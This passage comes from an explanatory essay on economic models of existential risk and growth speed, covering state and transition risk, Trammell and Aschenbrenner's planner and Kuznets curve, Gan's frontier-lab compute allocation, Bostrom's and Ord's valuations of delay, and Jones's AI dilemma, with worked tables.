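| 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.1 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.071 | 0.1 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Writers can easily assume a value of ζ without noticing. The EA Forum entry on state and step risk describes the risk of a transition as generally independent of how long the transition takes, which amounts to setting ζ at 1. Gan does the same for frontier AI, and so does *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which takes its division between the two kinds of risk from Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Many people who want slower AI development believe that haste makes each advance more dangerous, which implies that ζ is above 1. Setting ζ at 1 excludes their view by assumption.

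ζ is hard to measure from historical data. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if technology has long grown at a roughly constant percentage rate, a rise in the hazard rate must come from each proportional advance becoming more dangerous. There would then be little historical evidence about how a different growth rate would affect the hazard rate.

### The safest speed

A real civilisation probably faces both kinds of risk. Let a be its state risk and b its transition risk over the whole risky period at baseline speed. If it multiplies its speed by m throughout, cumulative risk becomes:

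H(m) = a/m + b × m^(ζ − 1)

Higher speed always reduces the state part. If ζ is 1 or less, it never increases the transition part, so faster is always safer. If ζ is above 1, the two parts move in opposite directions, and there is a speed at which the total is lowest:

m* = [a / ((ζ − 1) × b)]^(1/ζ)

If a = 0.3, b = 0.1 and ζ = 2, the safest speed is √3, about 1.7 times the baseline. Moving from the baseline to that speed lowers cumulative risk from 0.4 to 0.346 and raises the chance of survival from 67.0% to 70.7%. At three times the baseline speed, cumulative risk is back at 0.4, and any faster speed is riskier than the baseline.

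The answer is sensitive to ζ:

| ζ | Safest speed (baseline = 1) | Survival at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.3 | 76.1% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 70.7% |
| 3 | 1.14 | 67.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 67.0% |
| 5 | 0.94 | 67.2% |

The mix of state and transition risk matters as much. If the state risk is 0.1, the transition risk is 0.3 and ζ is 2, the safest speed is 0.58 times the baseline. Two people who agree on the formula, the total risk and ζ could still disagree about whether the world should speed up or slow down, because they divide the total differently between the two kinds of risk.

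The formula can also imply that slowing AI development reduces risk only slightly, even under a strong belief in the dangers of haste. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI, assumes, like Gan's model, a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and an equal split between state and transition risk, about 0.693 each. With ζ at 2, full speed is exactly the safest speed. With ζ at 3, the safest speed is 0.79 times full speed, but the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 73%. This calculation changes the speed by the same factor throughout and assumes that nobody learns anything from the extra time.

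### Slowing down and stopping

A civilisation that faces only transition risk can escape it by stopping development, as with Bostrom's urn, because the later experiments then never happen, whereas slowing down only postpones them.

Suppose ten experiments remain, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe. If ζ is 1, the chance of surviving all ten is 81.7% at any speed, while stopping after the fourth raises the chance of survival to 92.2%. If ζ is 0.5, stopping altogether removes the transition risk, but slowing to a hundredth of the original speed multiplies it by ten, because a programme that took 50 years now takes 5,000 and the annual risk falls only to a tenth of its original level.

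State risk limits how long stopping is safer than continuing. Suppose the civilisation also faces a state risk of 0.1% a year, which ends when it completes the tenth experiment. The last six experiments would take 30 years and add about 0.15 to cumulative risk, including the state risk during those years. If the civilisation stops after the fourth experiment, it takes about 151 years to accumulate the same amount. Stopping therefore gives the better chance of survival for about 151 years, and continuing does after that.

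A temporary pause is closer to slowing down than to stopping. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the transition risk of AI stops during a pause, but the state risk continues at the level of the models that already exist. When the pause ends, the remaining experiments are still to come. If ζ is 1 and nothing has improved in the meantime, the pause has only added state risk. Someone who supports a pause because it would suspend dangerous experiments therefore also needs to argue that the experiments will be safer later or that the pause will become permanent.

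### What changed in the 2025 revision

The claims have become more qualified over successive versions. In the early version, Aschenbrenner wrote that faster growth would raise risk at first but improve humanity's chances in the long run, and that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. In the December 2024 text, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argued that the conflict between growth and survival is typically an illusion. They allowed that the effect on transition risk is ambiguous, but concluded that concern for long-term survival should usually motivate faster development.

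According to the abstract of the 23 December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner now find that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and less cumulative risk. The result also allows for growth that is too fast, a possibility that the older headline claim made easy to overlook.

In the 2024 formula for transition risk, the hazard rate is zero when development stops, so stopping is always the safest choice. Passages from the revision that appear in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, consider transition risk and state risk together. When the hazard rate rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation (ζ above 1), the safest growth rate may be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The revision criticises earlier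 work for assuming that stagnation is safe, which would be true only if existing technology posed no state risk.

2PM concludes that slowing technological progress usually increases the total probability of collapse and that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. This doesn't follow from the safest rate being positive. For example, with a state part of 0.001, a transition part of 0.4 and ζ at 2, the safest rate is positive but only a twentieth of the baseline. Showing that the world should not slow down requires showing that it is moving no faster than the safest rate, which takes estimates of both kinds of risk and of ζ. The abstract's claim that the rate "may easily be high" matters more for policy than the claim that it is positive, but it also depends much more on those estimates.

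### If the hazard never falls

The state-risk argument for speed assumes that the world becomes safe at some higher level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that the model without policy gives no reason to believe this. They write that if technology has made the world more dangerous so far, anyone who accelerates on the basis of the model does so in the blind hope that the trend will reverse. Thorstad's doubts about the "time of perils" hypothesis apply fully here. In his early version, Aschenbrenner also conceded that an eventual catastrophe might be impossible to avert under some conditions.

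Part of their answer is that if the hazard rate never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration can't make it more likely. If the hazard rate does fall far enough, acceleration helps. So for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives indefinitely, acceleration is at least as good as going slower in both cases.

This answer works only if the date of the catastrophe doesn't matter. Suppose the second level in the earlier example has no safe level after it, so the hazard rate stays at 0.5% a year forever. At baseline speed, the civilisation reaches the second level in 50 years and lasts about 239 years on average. If it reaches that level in 25 years, it lasts about 220 on average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten a civilisation's life expectancy when catastrophe is certain.

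Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to safety after the second level and a 90% chance to permanent danger. Doubling the speed raises the probability of indefinite survival by about 1.2 percentage points, but it shortens civilisation's survival by an average of 19 years if the danger is permanent. A person who puts enormous value on a very long future will accept that trade, while one who cares mainly about people alive now and in the next few generations may not.

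The other part of their answer is a reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Even if every new technology makes the world more dangerous, a richer society may be willing to give up more consumption for safety, and the hazard rate may then rise for a time before it declines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea in economics that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer. Thorstad criticised an earlier draft's version of this argument, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model withstands the criticism. But the argument requires governments to respond to danger roughly as well as an ideal planner would. In their 2024 conclusion, they accept that a sufficiently severe and lasting policy failure could make slower development safer.

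## How safety work enters the model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model does not explain why the hazard rate would fall. In their fuller model, it can fall because people become willing to pay for safety as they get richer. Safety could also come from technology itself, for example if advances in biology allow vaccines to be developed faster. Or it could come from slow work, such as building institutions, that takes the same number of years however fast research advances. Whether a general acceleration of technology makes a civilisation safer depends on which of these sources of safety a modeller includes in the hazard function.

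| Source of safety | Hazard rate | Effect of accelerating all technology on cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Depends on technology and on how much consumption a planner gives up | Lowers it, if utility curvature is above 1 |
| Technology itself | Depends on technology alone | Lowers it, if the total is finite |
| The calendar | Depends on technology and on the date | Can raise it without limit |

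### A planner who gives up consumption

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model, the technology level A is the most that a society could consume. A planner, meaning an imagined government that decides for everyone, chooses the fraction x that people actually consume. The rest goes on safety. Some of it is spending, for example on pandemic detection, and some is income that people forgo because the planner bans a risky way of producing things. Consumption is C = A × x, and the hazard rate is:

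h = c × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

The constant c sets the scale of the hazard rate. The exponent α measures how fast new technology raises the hazard rate if policy stays the same, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. If β is 2, giving up 1% of consumption lowers the hazard rate by about 2%.

Because β exceeds α, a society can become safer without reducing its consumption. Replacing x with C/A gives h = c × C^β / A^(β−α), so the hazard falls steadily if the society holds its consumption constant and puts everything it gains from new technology into safety. If β were no larger than α, this wouldn't lower the hazard, and a society could avoid eventual catastrophe only by letting its consumption fall to zero.

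The planner maximises expected utility, discounted at a rate r. The utility of consumption is (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or log C when γ is 1, where γ is the utility curvature. An extra 1% of consumption is then worth C^(1−γ)/100 this year. Giving up 1% instead lowers the hazard by β%, which is worth β × h × v/100, where v is the expected discounted value of everything still to come. The planner therefore spends nothing on safety as long as:

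C^(1−γ) > β × h × v

Once the two sides are equal, the planner gives up just enough consumption each year to keep them equal.

In a poor society with primitive technology, the hazard is low, the future isn't worth much and extra consumption is valuable. So the planner accepts each risky technology as it arrives, and the hazard rises. Later the society values its future more and extra consumption less, so it gives up a growing share of what it could consume. If γ is above 1, the hazard then falls towards zero. This rise and fall is the existential risk Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the decline forward. It can also lower the hazard before anyone is richer, because the planner accepts less risk when the future looks better.

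On this curve, the hazard rises only while the planner spends nothing on safety, and it starts falling as soon as spending begins. This is unrealistic, because safety spending and danger have arguably risen together over the last century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a different hazard function, in which the first safety spending is extremely effective, gives a smooth curve with the same long-run pattern.

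### Why survival requires curvature above 1

After the planner starts spending on safety, the hazard rate is C^(1−γ)/(β × v). This rate falls only if the value of an extra 1% of consumption shrinks relative to the value of the future.

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. A very rich society gains almost nothing from becoming 1% richer, but it would still lose a whole future of near-maximum utility in a catastrophe. So it keeps giving up more consumption for safety, and the hazard falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, which is fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite.

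When γ is below 1, utility has no ceiling. An extra 1% of consumption becomes more valuable as the society gets richer, and in the long run its value grows as fast as the value of the future, so the planner stops making the world safer and the hazard settles at a constant rate. When γ is exactly 1, an extra 1% is always worth the same while the value of the future grows steadily. The hazard then falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to leave any chance of surviving forever.

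The table applies their long-run formulas with a discount rate and a growth rate of 2% a year, α at 1 and β at 2. (The arithmetic here, and any below that has no source, is for illustration.)

| γ | Value of an extra 1% of consumption after consumption doubles | Hazard rate in the long run | Survival possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 41% | Constant at 0.5% a year | No |
| 1 | Unchanged | Falls as 1/t | No |
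| 1.5 | Down 29% | Falls by 0.4% a year | Yes |

A γ above 1 guarantees only that the chance of survival isn't zero. With γ at 1.1, the hazard falls each year by less than 0.1% of its value. If it started at 0.18% a year and declined at that pace, the chance of surviving the decline would be about 15%.

The same threshold appears in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), which models transformative AI. If the planner's risk aversion, the counterpart of γ, is above 1, the planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI would speed up growth. If it is 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more risk, and the amount depends on how much AI would speed up growth.

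### The 2024 simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the planner's choices with these values:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Discount rate | 2% a year |
| Utility curvature, γ | 1.5 |
| Growth of technology | 2% a year |
| Starting technology level | 2 |
| α | 1 |
| β | 2 |
| c | 0.00012 |

The first year can stand for 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 for the present. The discount rate, γ and the growth rate are central estimates from macroeconomics. The starting technology level makes a year of life today worth about four times a year's consumption per person. The values of c, α and β are chosen to give a hazard rate of about 0.1% a year today and to make the graph clearly show a rise, then a decline that begins around year 100.

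From year 75 onward, the probability of survival is about 65%, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43. The hazard rises for 25 years from now to a peak of about 0.18% a year, but this period adds only about 0.035 to the cumulative risk. More than nine-tenths of the risk comes during the long decline afterwards. The 65% therefore depends mostly on how quickly the hazard falls, which depends on α and β. Nobody has measured either, so the figure is an example of what the model can produce, not a forecast.

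In this simulation, the ten-year leap forward in technology raises the probability of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Lowering the hazard rate by about 2.6% at every future date would have the same effect. More patience would also help. With these parameters, halving the planner's discount rate lowers the hazard rate in the distant future by about 43%, while permanently doubling the level of technology lowers it by about 13%.

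The abstract of the December 2025 revision keeps the Kuznets curve but doesn't include the 65% or 0.7-point figures. Both come from the 2024 version and shouldn't be cited as results of the revision.

A planner also changes the result for transition risk. Without policy, running experiments faster raises this risk whenever ζ, the exponent on the speed of development, is above 1. Once the 2024 planner is already giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration raises the risk only if ζ is above 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 when β is 2 and γ is 1.5. The threshold is higher because, in this model, a single sacrifice of consumption protects against every experiment under way at the time. This assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the formula overstates the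 effect.

### Safety that keeps its own calendar

The planner adjusts x as technology advances. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, described earlier, x improves only with the date: the hazard rate is A × x, with x = (1 + t)^(−2) and A = (1 + t)^k. Cumulative risk is then:

H = ∫₀^∞ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt = 1/(1 − k) if k < 1, and infinite otherwise

Survival becomes impossible once k reaches 1, but the damage starts well before that:

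| k | Cumulative risk | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no new technology) | 1 | 36.8% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | Infinite | 0 |

If k is between 1 and 2, the hazard rate falls every year, and people would see their world getting safer, but the rate doesn't fall fast enough for anyone to survive indefinitely.

This is the formal case for caution. It also reverses the argument that stagnation ends in catastrophe, which Works in Progress' *Securing posterity* explains in plain language. That argument holds if safety comes only from wealth or technology. In the counterexample, protection keeps improving after technology stops advancing, so stopping gives the best chance of survival in the table.

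Most real protection is probably a mixture. To represent one, multiply the hazard by A^(−s), where s measures how much protection arrives together with new technology. The hazard becomes A^(1−s) × (1 + t)^(−2). Speeding technology up from k = 0.5 to k = 1.5 now has these effects:

| s | Survival at k = 0.5 | Survival at k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 26.4% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% |
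| 1.5 | 44.9% | 56.5% |

Acceleration helps if new technology brings more protection than danger, and does harm if it brings more danger. Then the missing protection has to come from safety work that progresses with calendar time, and faster development leaves less time for that work.

In Gan's model of a frontier AI lab, safety research also takes a minimum amount of time. Capability research speeds up as the lab acquires more computing power, but safety knowledge grows faster only if the lab gives safety a larger share of that power. In Gan's main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed monthly ceiling on risk allows, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab gives all its computing power to safety, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. At full speed, development lasts 18 months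 in total, and safety gets 5% of the computing power.

That result depends on the assumption that safety research doesn't benefit from scale. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* treats this as uncertain and varies it, along with other features, when comparing rules for dividing a lab's computing power. If safety research speeds up along with everything else, the case for Gan's calendar is much weaker.

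### Speeding up protection alone

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, or delaying dangerous ones until the protective ones are ready. The forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* lists it as an alternative to both accelerating through the time of perils and shutting development down.

For example, suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in year 20 and a complete defence against it in year 40. The hazard rate is 1% a year between those years and zero otherwise.

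| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Year 20 | Year 40 | 81.9% |
| Everything at half speed | Year 40 | Year 80 | 67.0% |
| Everything at double speed | Year 10 | Year 20 | 90.5% |
| Only the dangerous technology at double speed | Year 10 | Year 40 | 74.1% |
| Dangerous technology delayed by ten years | Year 30 | Year 40 | 90.5% |
| Only the defence at double speed | Year 20 | Year 20 | 100% |

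In the table, delaying the dangerous technology by ten years does as much good as doubling the speed of everything, and speeding up the defence alone does better than either. A model with a single speed setting covers only the first three rows, which on their own suggest that faster is safer. In such a model, changing the speed multiplies both dates by the same factor, so the danger always arrives before the defence, and going faster can only shorten the gap between them.

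Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that their results apply only to faster movement along the path that technology would have followed anyway. Subsidising a risky technology that nobody would otherwise have invented, or bringing one forward without also bringing forward its safeguards, may raise cumulative risk.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* explains that inventors in Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, and in an earlier model by Jones, can work on either conventional technology or safety technology. A larger economy is more dangerous in any given year, but it sooner becomes rich enough to move its researchers into safety work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner report that numerical estimates for the 2020 model also suggest that acceleration lowers cumulative risk or leaves it unchanged. In that model, however, the acceleration comes from faster population growth, and an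 ideal planner assigns the extra researchers. The estimates are therefore weak evidence about a world in which the extra researchers mostly work on the dangerous technology.

An AI lab faces the same choice when it allocates computing power. Gan distinguishes two kinds of pause. Both stop dedicated capability research, but one uses the freed computing power to serve customers, while the other uses it for safety research. Only the second adds to safety knowledge. Gan also describes a plan called "learn-then-replay", in which the lab first puts all its computing power into safety and then follows its original development path some months late. Because its computing power has grown in the meantime, a lab that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half.

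In one version of the plan, all the computing power that the replay doesn't need goes into safety research. Customers get no services for the first two years, and over five years they lose 13% of the services' value. The probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 8% figure assumes that safety research is just productive enough for the plan to meet Gan's limits on monthly risk and on delay.

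Differential development assumes that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones and advance them separately, which von Neumann doubted. Some safety research may also help a lab build more capable systems. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* allows for this spillover and for safety knowledge that transfers poorly to stronger models. In the example above, if work on the defence also brought the danger forward by ten years, doubling the speed of the defence would leave ten years of exposure instead of none.

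### How far real policy is from the planner's

The argument that wealth leads to safety depends on someone behaving roughly like the planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that writers had mostly asserted the time of perils without a strong defence, as Thorstad emphasised in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). According to the EA Forum *Summary* of *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft the best argument for the hypothesis. He objects that consumption drives the risk in that draft, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. A society would still know how to engineer a virus if it decided to consume less.

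Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the 2024 model is robust to this criticism, and in one respect it is, because the hazard now rises directly with technology. But the planner still controls the danger by giving up consumption, and the assumption that β exceeds α guarantees that this always works well enough. A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspects that the 2020 result depended on a similar assumption, that safety research cuts risk exponentially and fast. Thorstad's objection therefore still applies in a narrower form. Someone who doubts that any acceptable sacrifice could contain the danger of advanced biotechnology or AI is doubting that β exceeds α, and the model provides no evidence on that point.

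Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use these estimates to work out how effective safety spending might be. On those figures, spending $400 billion over ten years, or about 0.064% of the value of world consumption, would cut the hazard rate by more than 5.4%. That implies a β of at least 87, whereas the simulation uses 2. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure is probably far too low as a measure of safety effort in their model, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work done mainly for other reasons.

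If β is 87 and the simulation's other values stay the same, the planner would already be giving up about 3.5% of consumption, and the hazard rate would be about a twentieth of its level without that sacrifice. This extrapolates from an estimate about a small amount of spending to a very large amount, so the 3.5% is not a target. But a world that followed the planner's rule would look very different from the present one.

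Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation shows roughly how severe a policy failure must be before slower development becomes safer. If the government starts paying for safety in year 150, about 50 years after the planner would, and then follows the ideal policy, the chance of survival from the present falls from 65% to about 60%. If it starts in year 200, the chance is about 42%.

If the ten-year leap in technology occurs but the government still starts in year 150, society lives with more dangerous technology and no extra protection until then. The leap lowers the chance of survival by about 1.7 percentage points, whereas it raises it by 0.7 points when the planner is in charge. Even when the government's fixed start date is only 20 years late, the leap does slight harm. The case for speed depends most on whether safety policy responds to technology or follows a fixed political schedule.

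A bad policy response does not by itself justify slowing all technological development. If safety spending is as cheap and effective as Shulman and Thornley's figures imply, funding it directly would reduce risk far more than any change in the speed of development. The planner model is not an argument against regulation either, since technology makes the planner's world safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject the interpretation that x should never be far below 1.

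Getting richer may not reduce the risk at all when the danger comes from rivalry. A commenter in the thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that countries may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however high their consumption is. A rich country has more to lose from defeat as well as from a catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly find that the risk from AGI depends partly on market structure and institutions, which affect how competitors, rather than a single planner, divide resources between speed and safety.

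## How the outcomes are scored

In the ten-step model with a background risk of 0.1% a year, the safe-and-slow policy has a 74.0% chance of reaching technological maturity, against 70.1% for the go-fast policy, but it gets there 150 years later. Which policy is better depends on how much a mature future is worth and on whether it matters when that future begins. Modellers who agree on every probability can still disagree about this. (Figures without a source are again illustrations.)

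### What a percentage point of survival is worth

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) opens with an apparent argument for speed. Bostrom supposes that a mature civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and run simulated human minds on computers powered by its stars. He assumes that there are 10^13 stars, that each can power 10^42 computing operations a second, and that each mind needs 10^17 operations a second. This gives 10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38 minds living at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer for each second.

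But a future that large also makes safety more valuable. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of colonisation only by years or decades. If a billion good years lie ahead, a year of delay loses one billionth of their value, while an extra percentage point in the probability of survival adds one hundredth. That percentage point is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years, and Bostrom gives roughly the same figure. He concludes that anyone who wants to maximise total well-being should put safety before speed.

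The rate depends heavily on how long the future is and whether the modeller discounts it. Suppose a delay would raise the chance of survival from 70% to 71%. The longest delay worth accepting is then:

| Assumptions | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Future ends in a billion years, no discounting | 14 million years |
| Future ends in 10,000 years, no discounting | 141 years |
| Very long future, discount rate of 0.1% a year | 14 years |
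| Very long future, discount rate of 1% a year | 1.4 years |

A background risk of 0.1% a year also limits the delay to 14 years, no matter how long the future is or how patient the modeller is. Bostrom's rate assumes that the delay itself carries no such risk.

He also has to assume that value is additive, so that a future with twice as many good lives is twice as good, and that lives that would otherwise never begin count in full. Without that assumption, the possible people of the next billion years no longer outweigh everything else. Someone who counts only people alive today would consider a delay of even a few decades very bad, because many of them would die before it ended.

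In the ten-step model, the slow policy delays maturity by 150 years and raises the chance of reaching it by 3.9 percentage points. If only mature years count, and they end on the same date under both policies, the slow policy scores higher when that date is more than about 2,900 years away, which is far less than a billion years.

### A fixed end date or a moving one

Bostrom's calculation assumes that the date when humanity's future ends is fixed. Ord wrote *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research institute Forethought, to show how much depends on this assumption. He imagines all kinds of progress, including in science, institutions and moral norms, happening a year earlier. If the end date stays the same, humanity loses a year at today's quality of life and gains one at the final quality, which could be much higher. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity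 loses the year at today's quality without gaining another.

To see the difference, take a civilisation with five centuries left, whose quality of life rises by one unit each century, and move its progress forward by one century:

| | Century 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Progress advanced, end date fixed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
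| Progress advanced, end comes forward too | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 14 |

With a moving end date, the loss is always the value of the period skipped, however steeply quality rises afterwards. Skipping a period is a loss only if that period is worth having. Someone who thinks the suffering of farmed animals makes the present worse than nothing would count skipping it as a gain.

Ord's fixed endings include the death of the sun and an asteroid impact. His moving ones include nuclear war, exhausted resources and a civilisation weighed down by bureaucracy. He doesn't say which kind is more likely or argue that progress is bad. Even a small chance that the end date is fixed may be enough to justify speed. If the final years are ten times as good as present ones, advancing progress by a year gains the value of nine present years if the date is fixed and loses the value of one if it moves. Speed is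 then worthwhile if the chance of a fixed date is above 10%.

Ord also mentions a case between these two, in which the whole path of the hazard rate moves forward by a year. This is how state risk works in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model. Write h for the chance of catastrophe this year, v for the value of this year and V for the expected value of the whole future. Skipping the year gives up v but avoids a risk h of losing V, so it is a gain if:

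h × V > v

At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, skipping a dangerous year is worthwhile only if the value of the future, V, is greater than that of 1,000 years like this one. If the danger will eventually pass, V is probably far larger, and skipping the year gains much more than it loses. If the hazard rate and the quality of life never change, V is exactly 1,000 years, and skipping one makes no difference.

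These ways of scoring also rank the two policies in the ten-step model differently, although the probabilities are the same in every row:

| What counts | Go-fast | Safe-and-slow |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching maturity | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| Mature years before year 1,000 | 666 | 592 |
| Mature years before year 10,000 | 6,980 | 7,256 |
| 1,000 mature years, whenever they begin | 701 | 740 |
| All years before year 1,000, counted equally | 709 | 766 |

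The go-fast policy scores higher only in the second row, where the end date is fixed and fairly close and the years before maturity add nothing to the score. In the fourth row, each civilisation gets its full thousand years whenever it matures, so delay does not lower its score.

### Discounting and curvature

One reason economists give later benefits less weight is pure time preference, which discounts a benefit simply because it comes later. Ord thinks this is a poor foundation for the case for progress. If faster progress shortens the future, this discounting would make it look good only by neglecting the people who lose by it.

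Economists also expect people to be richer in the future, so an extra dollar will do them less good. With utility curvature, γ, at 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was. That is a reason to discount future dollars but not future lives, because a richer person doesn't lose less by dying. Discount rates taken from financial markets reflect both this effect and time preference. A modeller who applies such a rate to survival therefore gives the future too little weight, even by the standards of someone with ordinary time preference.

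Growing wealth in fact raises the value of life relative to consumption. In Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, a draft of the paper that he published in 2016, this is why a society may want to stop growing. In his Russian roulette model, each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a proportion g, but with a small probability π it kills everyone in that generation. For small gains, research is worthwhile if:

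g > [π / (1 − π)] × v(c), where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is the utility of consumption and u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of it. The ratio v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If γ is below 1, v(c) can stay constant, and a society that starts research never has a reason to stop. If γ is 1 or more, v(c) rises with consumption until further growth is not worth even a tiny risk. When Jones adds life-saving research to the model, consumption growth may only slow, for example from 4% to 1% a year, because researchers move into life-saving work.

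### When Jones's planner stops

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, applies the same reasoning to AI. A planner chooses T, the number of years for which to run an advanced AI system. Each year of use multiplies consumption by e^g but brings a hazard δ of human extinction. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the risk come at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. Expected utility is:

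e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

N is the population, ρ the discount rate and c₀ consumption at the start. One more year of AI adds a proportion g to consumption and costs a chance δ of losing life worth v(c). The planner should therefore stop when:

v(c) = g/δ

Neither N nor ρ appears in this rule. A larger population or a longer future makes extinction a greater loss, but it also raises the benefit of growth by the same factor, because the survivors enjoy higher consumption for as long as they last. In Bostrom's comparison, however, speed only makes the good years start sooner, so a longer future makes speed less important. A very long future is therefore a strong reason to accept a delay, but not to give up a permanent improvement.

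Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times consumption per person, so v(c₀) is 6. He assumes AI would raise growth to 10% a year. He tries hazards of 1% and 2% a year, which he calls "completely made up". At 1%, the planner runs the AI until v(c) reaches 10.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction accepted |
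|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, v(c) rises by 1 each time consumption grows by a factor of e, so raising v(c) from 6 to 10 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. With γ at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57.

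At a hazard of 2% a year, the planner never starts the AI, whatever the curvature, because a year of use would lose the equivalent of 2% × 6 = 12% of a year's consumption to gain 10%. The hazard is an invented number, yet with logarithmic utility, doubling it from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction to never using the AI.

Jones also points out that people with different incomes should disagree about AI even if they share the same utility function. Extra consumption is worth more to a poor person, who therefore has more reason to take the gamble.

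### Longer lives

A second model in the same paper replaces the yearly hazard with a single gamble. If the planner adopts AI, everyone dies at once with probability δ. Otherwise growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, or consumption becomes infinite immediately, which Jones calls a singularity. He then asks what changes if AI also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction at which adoption is still worthwhile:

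| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity | Singularity and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 1.01, today's utility is about 6% of its ceiling, so a singularity justifies a far larger risk than 10% growth does. Even infinite consumption is not worth much more than 10% growth when γ is 2, because today's utility is already six-sevenths of its ceiling. Longer lives still add substantial value at high γ. With the lower death rate, people are less likely to die before enjoying the future, so the planner's effective discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5% a year. This makes a constant stream of utility worth a third more, enough to compensate for a 25% chance of losing it, and accounts for most of each figure in the longer-lives columns for γ of 2 or 3.

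Greater patience can make the planner more or less cautious, depending on whether AI reduces deaths. Jones lowers the discount rate so that the effective rate is 0.55% a year if AI doesn't reduce deaths and 0.05% if it does. For a singularity with γ at 2, the acceptable risk then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without the reduction in deaths, but rises from 30.4% to 91.2% with it. Part of the reason for the rise is that fewer deaths with an unchanged birth rate mean permanently faster population growth. In a simpler example without this faster growth, where the same number of people are born each year, doubling their lifespans still justifies a risk of up to 50%.

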